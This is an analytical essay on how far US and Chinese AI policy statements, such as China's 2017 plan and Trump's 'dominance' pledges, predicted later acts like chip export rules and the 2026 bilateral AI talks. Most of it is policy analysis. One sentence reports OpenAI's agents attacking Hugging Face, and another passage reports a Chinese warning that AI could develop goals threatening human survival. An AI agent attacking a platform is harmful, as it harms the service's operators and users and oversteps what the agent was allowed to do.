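Officials put China's computing power for AI at 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. Training the largest models depends more on how much computing power a single laboratory can use at a time, which the national total does not show.

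China's chip policy is just as ambiguous. Once the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China would have needed a domestic supply even if it wanted AI only for its factories and hospitals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that American technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres in the hope of reaching human-level AI. Because China cannot obtain enough chips, its spending will look restrained by comparison, whatever the government wants.

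Chinese laboratories are more open about their aims than the government is. The head of DeepSeek has said that the company is pursuing three routes to AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. These statements are also cheap talk, and some speakers had a financial motive for making them. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) described its path to AGI just before the company went public.

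Qian finds that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to require robots that learn by acting in the physical world, whereas leading American laboratories expect AI to improve itself mainly by writing code and doing research. The Chinese view suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian says scientists developed it largely from the bottom up and are gradually gaining influence over policy. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 meeting.

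The laboratories' work looks more like the American approach than this view would suggest. The AI company MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. At the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, an AI system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement", the usual American name for this approach. The institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop" and tied the research to the adoption targets of AI Plus, as a laboratory would if it wanted support from officials mainly concerned with adoption.

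Such work is useful even to a company with no interest in AGI, because software that writes code saves money. Qian therefore warns against using official mentions of AGI to judge how hard China is pushing towards advanced AI.

Open release is weak evidence that China is not racing for a decisive lead. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A government trying to keep a decisive technology to itself would have reason to prevent this. However, Sun sees open release as a commercial choice for companies short of computing power, and Chorzempa notes that official policy leaves them free to keep future models closed.

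The evidence best fits a government that is keeping the option of AGI open while some Chinese companies seriously pursue it. Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (interested but not convinced) is more accurate than "indifferent" or "racing".

### Whether silence is evidence

A government that said little about AGI might not have wanted it, or might have wanted it but preferred not to alarm its rivals. To judge which is more likely, an analyst has to estimate how often a government racing to build AGI would say little about it.

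Whether Chinese leaders would publicly announce a race to AGI depends on who they want to take part. If they wanted thousands of local officials and companies to work towards AGI, they would have to tell them, and they usually do so through a public plan. If they wanted two or three laboratories to do it, they could give the order in private.

To use invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing, and suppose 15% of governments that were not racing would still feature AGI prominently in their plans. If 80% of governments running a broad national race would do so, the lack of such emphasis lowers the analyst's estimate to about 9%. If only 20% of governments running a narrow, secretive race would do so, the estimate falls only to about 29%. The near absence of AGI from central documents is therefore good evidence against a broad mobilisation but almost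 none against a small programme.

The silence has also become less complete. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view. It did not call for slower development. It suggests that people close to the leadership take very advanced AI seriously, but governments that want to build it first and governments that fear it both do that.

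### What the 2017 text predicted

Some parts of the 2017 plan were a good guide to later conduct, while others would have misled a rival that relied on them.

| In the 2017 plan | What followed | Value as a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout the economy and public services | AI Plus and its adoption targets | Good |
| Open-source development | China ranked first in downloads of open-source models, by its own count | Good |
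| A core industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | More than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 | Right direction, far too low |
| An international AI organisation | A formal proposal in 2025 | Good, but slow |
| Catching up in high-end chips | Still an official priority in December 2026 | Good on effort, poor on results |
| Breakthroughs in swarm, brain-inspired and quantum AI | Laboratories concentrated on large language models | Poor |
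| Overseas acquisitions and foreign research centres in China | A strong emphasis on self-reliance by 2026 | Poor |

In February 2018 Sheehan predicted that the wish-list approach would suit the plan's economic goals better than its scientific ones. That forecast has held up well. Local officials could subsidise companies and buy products that already worked, but they could not order a scientific breakthrough. The plan's drafters also did not foresee which breakthrough would matter. They listed natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, last among eight key technologies.

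Chinese officials have kept using the vocabulary of the 2017 plan more consistently than Chinese laboratories have. Swarm intelligence appeared again in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, and in December the industry ministry still promised to prepare for brain-inspired intelligence. The 2017 plan was a good guide to later official documents, but a rival that used it to forecast which models Chinese companies would build would have prepared for the wrong technology.

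China's shift towards self-reliance shows another limit of declared goals as evidence of intent. In 2017 the State Council encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign ones and invited foreign companies to open research centres in China. American export controls later changed what was possible. A plan can reveal what a government intends under the conditions it expects, but foreign governments can read the plan and change those conditions.

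Foreign governments have most reason to worry about the passages on military use, which are the hardest to check. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and weapons, and it told civilian researchers to share their results with the armed forces. China publishes a yearly total for the core AI industry but not for this work.

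## American pledges of AI dominance and what followed

American declarations about AI are shorter and more frequent than China's, and most are meant for the public rather than officials. A rival also has fewer years of American conduct to compare them with, because "dominance" became official policy only in January 2025.

### The order, the plan and the slogan

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The word "dominance" appears in it once, in a one-sentence statement of policy, while the title and the statement of purpose refer to leadership. Much of the order concerns earlier rules. Officials had to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's order on AI safety and, where the law allowed, undo whatever stood in the way of the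 new policy. The order provided no funding and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July 2025, places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan treats dominance as something still to be achieved, whereas the earlier order aims to sustain it. The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, describes the benefits as "economic and security" ones, so a foreign reader's impression depends partly on which version they read.

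Zhang (2025), in *China's New AI Plan*, compared America's AI Action Plan with China's AI Plus opinions, which appeared about a month later. "National security" occurs 24 times in the American text and once in the Chinese one, which does not mention the military. But Zhang also describes the American plan as a list of recommendations that its backers would still have to negotiate with other agencies. *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, calls the plan's goals "nonbinding".

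Trump has since reduced the aim to a slogan. In a television interview in July 2026, he said that whichever country was number one would win and that America was "substantially number one", as IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reports. On 13 September he told reporters at a golf tournament in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

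### How much was new

Trump's first executive order on AI, from February 2019, had already made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in the field. The 2025 order repeated "sustain and enhance" but replaced "leadership position" with "dominance."

Democrats had stated much the same aim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article about how talk of an AI race is used in arguments over regulation, collects several examples. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules for AI. In his farewell address of January 2025, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. Four months later the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing, "we want to win against China".

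A rival should expect almost any American government to promise to lead in AI, so such a promise should barely change the rival's estimate of that government's intent.

"Dominance" is a stronger word than "leadership", and fewer governments would choose it. The Trump administration uses it freely, though, so the word may reflect the administration's style more than its plans for China. In February 2025, for example, the administration also created a National Energy Dominance Council to increase energy production.

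The government's attitude to safeguards changed more than its aim did. Biden called for leadership and warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards, whereas the 2025 order describes some of his policies as barriers to innovation. The action plan still recommends research into controlling AI systems, tests of powerful models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A government that cared only about speed would have had little reason to include these measures.

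### What "dominance" could mean

The plan compares AI with the space race, which the United States "won". People could watch astronauts land on the Moon, but nobody in the administration has named an equally observable endpoint for AI. The official texts support at least four meanings of dominance, and a listener would check each differently.

| Meaning | Basis in the action plan | What a listener could check |
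|---|---|---|
| Market share | Export of American chips, models and software to allies | Foreign sales and use of American products |
| Technical lead | A demand for "the most powerful AI systems in the world" | The gap between the best American and Chinese models on the same tests |
| Military superiority | The promise of military benefits | Contracts, secure data centres and exercises, although much of this is secret |
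| Setting standards | The claim that the largest ecosystem sets them | Which country's standards foreign governments and companies adopt |

A technical lead is the easiest of the four to measure, and it can shrink quickly. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025, so by that measure the United States had a small lead to "sustain" when Trump signed the order. Military superiority is much harder to judge. The plan asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries use AI, and foreign analysts have even less information than those agencies.

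The four aims can also conflict. Selling advanced chips worldwide increases market share but may help a rival catch up. The plan encourages American companies to release open models because these could become global standards, but Chinese laboratories can also download them. A government can therefore undermine one kind of dominance while sincerely pursuing another, and a rival that does not know which kind the government wants may wrongly conclude that it is hypocritical or has changed its mind.

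Secretary of State Marco Rubio came closest to specifying the kind of dominance meant. In a statement that the White House (2025) released with the plan, he said America must remain "the dominant force" in AI and wanted the world to continue "to run on American technology". Countries can use American technology without being militarily inferior to anyone, so his statement is mainly about markets and standards.

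### Deregulation and data centres

Trump revoked Biden's safety order three days before he signed the dominance order, according to notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, so he deregulated first and gave a reason afterward, in the pledge. The action plan went further by advising agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. That year Congress debated a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI but did not enact it.

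Removing rules requires little sacrifice from a government and pleases the companies that had to follow them. Almost any administration friendly to business might have done it, whether or not it sought dominance, so deregulation adds little to the pledge as evidence of intent.

Support for data centres also began before Trump's return. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, and Trump replaced it that July with one meant to speed up federal permits. In the July 2026 interview, Trump said the AI industry needed twice as much electricity as the country had, and took credit for letting companies build their own power plants.

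Trump's support for data centres became stronger evidence of his intent once it became unpopular. By September 2026, two months before congressional elections, many communities were trying to block data centres because of electricity bills, water supplies and lost farmland. ABC News reported that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from the issue while Trump kept up his support. A president who cared little about the industry would have had good reason to join them. His persistence is therefore closer to a costly signal than anything in the order or the plan, but it doesn't show whether he wanted to dominate AI or to help American companies make money, because data centres serve both aims.

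### Chips for sale and chips withheld

Chip exports are a better test because the two motives lead to different policies. A government that wants a decisive lead over China should keep advanced chips from Chinese companies even if American firms lose sales, while one that mainly wants sales should let them sell.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its policy on AI exports. It began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips on a sliding scale worldwide and controlled exports of some models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that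 it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration's policy on direct chip sales to China was just as changeable. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. A government intent on a decisive technical lead would be unlikely to allow sales that help its rival close the gap in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

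The next major decision went the other way. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to stop them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a leading laboratory uses.
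- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.
- The systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

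The first provision fits a drive for a technical lead, because it hurts American chip makers as well as Chinese laboratories. The exemptions look more commercial, because they protect ordinary online business and give American cloud companies an advantage over foreign ones in five growing markets. The same rule tightened American policy but also relaxed it by formally abolishing most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on models.

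The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The US government may therefore have had no single view of how far to restrict China, and a rival that attributes one aim to the whole government will misread decisions in which one department prevailed over another. Politics may also have influenced the timing. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

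| Act | As part of a drive for a technical or military lead | As commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's safety order, January 2025 | Fits, if the rules slowed laboratories | Fits |
| Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Mostly works against it | Fits |
| Order promoting AI exports, July 2025 | Fits only weakly | Fits |
| Order speeding up data centre permits, July 2025 | Fits | Fits |
| Order against "woke AI" in government, July 2025 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
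| Approving H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025 | Works against it | Fits |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Fits | Mostly works against it |

Commercial motives explain more of the list than a drive for superiority over China does. The "woke AI" order comes from an American argument about culture and fits neither motive. Only the last two rows would help a rival much in telling the two motives apart.

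In an example with invented figures, a Chinese analyst starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the United States seeks a decisive lead. If 10% of governments with that aim would approve the chip sales, compared with 50% of governments with more commercial aims, the sales lower the analyst's estimate to about 8%. If 80% of governments seeking a decisive lead would issue the remote access rule, compared with 40% of commercial governments under pressure from their legislatures, the rule raises the estimate to about 15%. Together, the two acts leave the analyst less worried than at the start. If American aims hardened between 2025 and 2026, however, the later act deserves more weight than this calculation gives it.

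### A "hoax", then guardrails, then no robust regulation

In the autumn of 2026, Trump's statements about the risks of AI seemed to change every few weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down to let safety measures catch up. The next day in Ireland, Trump said "we can put guardrails" but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. On 14 September, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world as a hoax, as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail.

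Two weeks later Trump took reporters' questions after a lunch with the heads of AI companies, and Amodei was one of those who spoke, according to a transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026). In early November Trump again said that guardrails were acceptable. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in the Chinese city of Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then opposed "any form of robust regulation".

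News reports differ on which adjective Trump used. The Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also describes him as rejecting global rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) agrees with IANS. If he said "robust", he was ruling out strict rules at home as well as abroad, but if he said "globalist", he was objecting to international rules and could still have accepted American guardrails, as he had earlier that month. As with the translations of China's 2017 plan, a rival should establish the exact wording before drawing conclusions from it.

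These positions are closer than they sound, since a person can think that robots will not destroy the world, want a few rules, and oppose strict ones. In July, well before the argument with Amodei, Trump said that AI needed "some guard rails" but that he wanted to do as little as possible. Since then he has consistently said that the United States must stay ahead of China and that it should regulate lightly. A rival can give these two points some weight because he has repeated them to different audiences, but much less weight to his latest tone.

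A single conciliatory remark from such a speaker is weak evidence. Suppose a president who would accept limits on AI sounds conciliatory in 60% of his remarks, and one who would refuse them sounds conciliatory in 50%. One conciliatory remark then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten remarks, six of them conciliatory, have a combined ratio of only about 1.2, because the four hostile ones cancel most of the effect of the other six. Together, the ten remarks would raise the probability that he would accept limits from 30% to about 34%.

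Changes of tone can still reveal what a speaker is responding to. The "hoax" posts followed a public challenge from a company head, at a time when data centres had become an election issue. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had recast the safety debate in personal terms. A Chinese official would have been wrong to read the posts mainly as a message to China. In Shenzhen, however, Trump spoke directly to foreign leaders, and their host, Xi Jinping, wanted more cooperation on AI. A speaker trying to please them would not have attacked regulation, so the remark is somewhat better evidence that Trump opposes international limits. It could also have been a bargaining position, and IANS noted that he announced no new action.

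The remote access rule took effect on the day of that speech. Chinese companies that rented American chips abroad could learn much more about American policy from the licensing threshold than from either wording of the pledge.

Trump may also be undecided about what he wants. If so, there is no hidden aim to infer from his words, and Farrell's point about timing applies, because what other governments say and offer may still affect his decision.

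### Opponents at home or a settled aim?

Abiri argues that the language of an AI race has become an argument against regulation. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Senator Ted Cruz made the case in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Companies have made the same argument. In its comments on the forthcoming action plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and objected to a patchwork of state laws. Google asked for federal rules to override state ones. China's 2030 goal, which Chinese officials had used to motivate mayors, thus became a reason for Washington to limit state regulation of AI.

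Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three assumptions: that a technical lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. He thinks all three are wrong and attributes the argument's success to the interests it serves. Even if he is right, the speakers may be sincere, since a president can mistakenly believe that regulation will make the country lose the race. The article is better evidence that race talk is useful at home than that the people who use it do not want to win.

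Abiri's own examples also weaken the view that the pledges are only a weapon against regulation. Biden and Schumer too said that America must stay ahead of China, but they wanted safeguards and were not trying to defeat regulation. They may, however, have wanted to avoid looking weak or to present regulation as compatible with winning. Agreement between the parties is therefore stronger evidence that the aim is popular than that it is deeply held.

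The two views imply different conduct. If the pledges are aimed at domestic opponents, they should appear mostly during arguments over regulation and lead mostly to the removal of rules. Executive Order 14179 and the remarks of September 2026 fit this view well, as does America's readiness to sell chips to China, its supposed rival in the race. If leading in AI is a settled aim, governments of both parties should take similar steps to achieve it, including some that American companies dislike. Both administrations restricted chip exports to China and promoted data centres, which fits the second view.

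The American wish to stay ahead of China has outlasted two changes of president since 2019, so a Chinese planner should expect it to continue. The harsher vocabulary, and the claim that safeguards are incompatible with winning, have much more to do with the domestic dispute over regulation. A president who favoured regulation would test this distinction more cleanly, because if it is right, the export controls should survive and the talk of "dominance" should fade.

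## How Washington and Beijing have reacted to each other's AI statements

American officials and companies began quoting China's 2030 goal within months of its publication, usually to argue for something they wanted from their own government. Chinese officials have mostly answered American talk of dominance by calling for cooperation. It is much harder to show that either government changed its views or policy because of the other's statements.

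### The 2030 goal in American arguments

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference in November 2017 that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that the Chinese government had said so itself. In its plan, the State Council aimed to lead only in some technologies by 2025 and to be a main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Schmidt used his version to argue for a national AI strategy, more public money for research and a more welcoming immigration policy.

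He went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission took seriously "China's ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader". It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year, to reach $32 billion in 2026. US intelligence agencies wrote in their March 2025 annual threat assessment that China almost certainly had a strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030".

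The State Council's published goal described how good China's AI should become. It did not mention overtaking the United States, but the commission and the agencies described a plan to do so. The agencies may have had secret evidence for their wording, but a reader who knew the goal only from such documents would think China had announced something more hostile than it did.

Some experts disagreed with this reading. In June 2019 Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. He said the United States still had structural advantages in research and in basic technologies such as chips. Five years later the same commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. One of its members, Jacob Helberg,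 told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, a term that barely appears in the 2017 plan.

Companies have used Chinese competition to support their own requests. In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party meant to overtake the United States by 2030. It gave this warning while objecting to state AI laws, and in the same submission it asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The Chinese plan has little bearing on American copyright law, but a foreign deadline can make a domestic request sound urgent. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

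The people who invoked China's ambitions wanted research money, immigration, a crash programme or lighter rules. They probably held most of these views already, since one sentence from Beijing could hardly have led them to such different conclusions. Congress also did much less than they asked, and federal spending on non-military AI research never came close to $32 billion a year. Americans used the goal as a convenient argument, but there is little sign that it changed policy by itself.

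### Chinese replies to talk of dominance

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan, China published an action plan for the global governance of AI. Its thirteen points include open-source cooperation, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. Premier Li Qiang presented China's approach at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

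Both release dates depended on earlier decisions, even though the Chinese plan looks like a reply to the American one. Trump's January order gave officials 180 days to write the American plan, which made it due in late July, when Shanghai holds its annual conference. Chinese officials could not have drafted and approved thirteen points in the three days between the two releases. China had also launched a similar Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when Joe Biden was president and "dominance" was not yet official American policy. At most, the American plan affected how Chinese officials presented a text they would have published anyway.

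Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople took the same position in 2026, though they were rarely answering an American official. In June, Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". Global Times' *‘AI should not be owned by major countries’* (2026) describes the remark as a response to Western media. In July, after Trump mentioned possible AI talks, Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had already agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

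In September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether talks between the US and China would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said China wanted the talks to continue but supported the UN as the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). This preference is more informative than China's general praise of cooperation because it shows where Chinese officials would like countries to negotiate the rules.

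On 16 November, Mao opposed political or ideological divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*. The same day, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. The report of Mao's remarks appeared before dawn Washington time, so she was probably not responding to the new rule. A researcher matching statements to acts only by date could easily mistake one for a reply to the other.

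China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, addressed Americans more directly in an interview that *Newsweek* published on 30 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a race in which the two countries kept catching up with each other, "not a wrestle in which one either wins or loses". He asked the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called for "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race. To defend openness, he pointed out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used a Chinese open model in July to stop an attack by OpenAI's agents.

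This appeal also suited China's commercial interests, because Chinese companies lead the market for open models and want access to American chips. The Chinese government would have this reason to ask for openness whether or not it sought dominance. Chinese leaders also speak differently at home. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, they told officials about fierce international competition. None of the conciliatory statements withdrew the 2030 goal.

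### Did talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of one side winning it. They argued that the rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages slow and inclusive discussion of how to use AI well and makes other countries look like enemies. It could also start a race by convincing each side that the other would not hold back. But they thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitious goals.

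*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat because they would gain from a more competitive policy. They accept that some of these people probably believe what they say.

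*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will one day allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he doubts that China is racing for such an advantage, and China's 2030 goal, which concerns research and industry, does not disprove his view.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent American supporter of racing China, wrote about what could happen if and when "the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", as quoted by Amadori and colleagues. His wording implies that even he thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet fully mobilized.

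But the fact that Americans told this story first does not prove that Chinese leaders acted on it. Edemilson Paraná tries to make that connection in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Paraná argues that race narratives can become "performative". If each side assumes that its own restraint will only help the other, both will think it rational to speed up. American restrictions then encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese advances persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions.

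But most of the links in Paraná's account are actions rather than statements. Export controls would give China a reason to make its own chips even if no American had mentioned a race. Paraná also calls the AI rivalry the latest stage of a longer dispute over semiconductors, digital platforms and manufacturing, which suggests that much of the rivalry would exist without the rhetoric.

### The case that capabilities and acts mattered more

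Critics of the rhetoric explanation can argue that the United States and China would have competed almost regardless of how their governments described AI, because each was watching what the other could do. AI promised economic and military benefits, both countries had the companies and engineers to pursue them, and each government could see the other's progress without relying on slogans.

The history of the 2017 plan supports this view. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the match had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. In that match a company demonstrated its capability, and no American declaration accompanied it.

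A few other cases allow a rough comparison of bold words with demonstrated ability:

| Event | Bold national goal or claim? | New evidence of capability? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's victory, 2016 | No | Yes | Helped turn Chinese leaders' attention to AI |
| President Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, 2017 | Yes | Little | Americans quoted it often, but it did not make Russia their main rival in AI |
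| The United Arab Emirates' strategy to be a world leader in AI by 2031 | Yes | Little | Washington worried mainly about Emirati companies' ties to China, and agreed in 2025 to a large data centre project with American chips |
| Release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | No | Yes | Trump called it a "wake-up call" |

The United Arab Emirates is the most useful comparison because its goal closely resembles China's. If China's words alone had caused the alarm, the Emirati goal should have caused some too. But the Emirates is also an American partner and much smaller than China, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability. It also does not show that China's words added nothing, because a claim to lead the world may matter only when it comes from a country that might succeed. Researchers cannot measure what the 2030 goal added because no country as capable as China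 has kept quiet about its ambitions.

American conduct also fits poorly with the idea that rhetoric came to determine policy. The administration that promised dominance also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Rendall and colleagues cite these sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, and they do not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. If race talk did create a race, it was not pursued with full effort on at least some of the most important measures.

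### Why words and acts are hard to separate

Governments often speak and act at nearly the same time. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. If Chinese officials became more determined afterwards, the speech, the restrictions or both could have caused it. The speech may also have made the restrictions look like part of an effort to hold China back rather than a narrow military precaution.

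Several events could likewise have prompted Xi Jinping to tell the Politburo in April 2025 that China should seize the advantage in AI. Trump had signed the dominance order in January, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the best American ones, and Washington had begun to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip. Xi could also have been following a policy that dated from 2017.

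The reasons officials give in public do not settle whether one country's statements caused the other's reaction, because those reasons are cheap talk too. An American senator who cites China's 2030 goal may have been alarmed by satellite images of data centres but be allowed to quote only the published plan. A Chinese official can blame American "dominance" for a programme the government had already decided to fund.

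Internal records would be better evidence, as they were for the Berlin crisis. Researchers would want assessments from just before and just after a declaration, with no important act in between. The second half of 2017 may be a good period for studying American reactions, because the Chinese plan was new and the most restrictive chip controls were still years away. The plan's words probably mattered if intelligence agencies raised their estimates of China's ambitions that autumn and cited the plan, and probably mattered less if the agencies raised them only after new models or large chip purchases.

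Drafts of budget requests could also help show whether the 2030 goal affected the amount requested. If officials had already completed a request for AI research when the plan appeared, and then added a paragraph about 2030 without changing the amount, the goal would have justified the request but not caused it. A larger amount in the next draft would suggest that the goal caused the increase, provided nothing else had changed.

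### The AI talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have also talked directly about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, but neither side announced a second round before Biden left office. A new series of talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called these talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism.

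Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts both agreements under one of its eight items. The list also includes tariff cuts and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

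Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's published account of the talks uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so a foreign analyst would be wrong to read the dialogue's name as an American announcement about machines far more capable than people.

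Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

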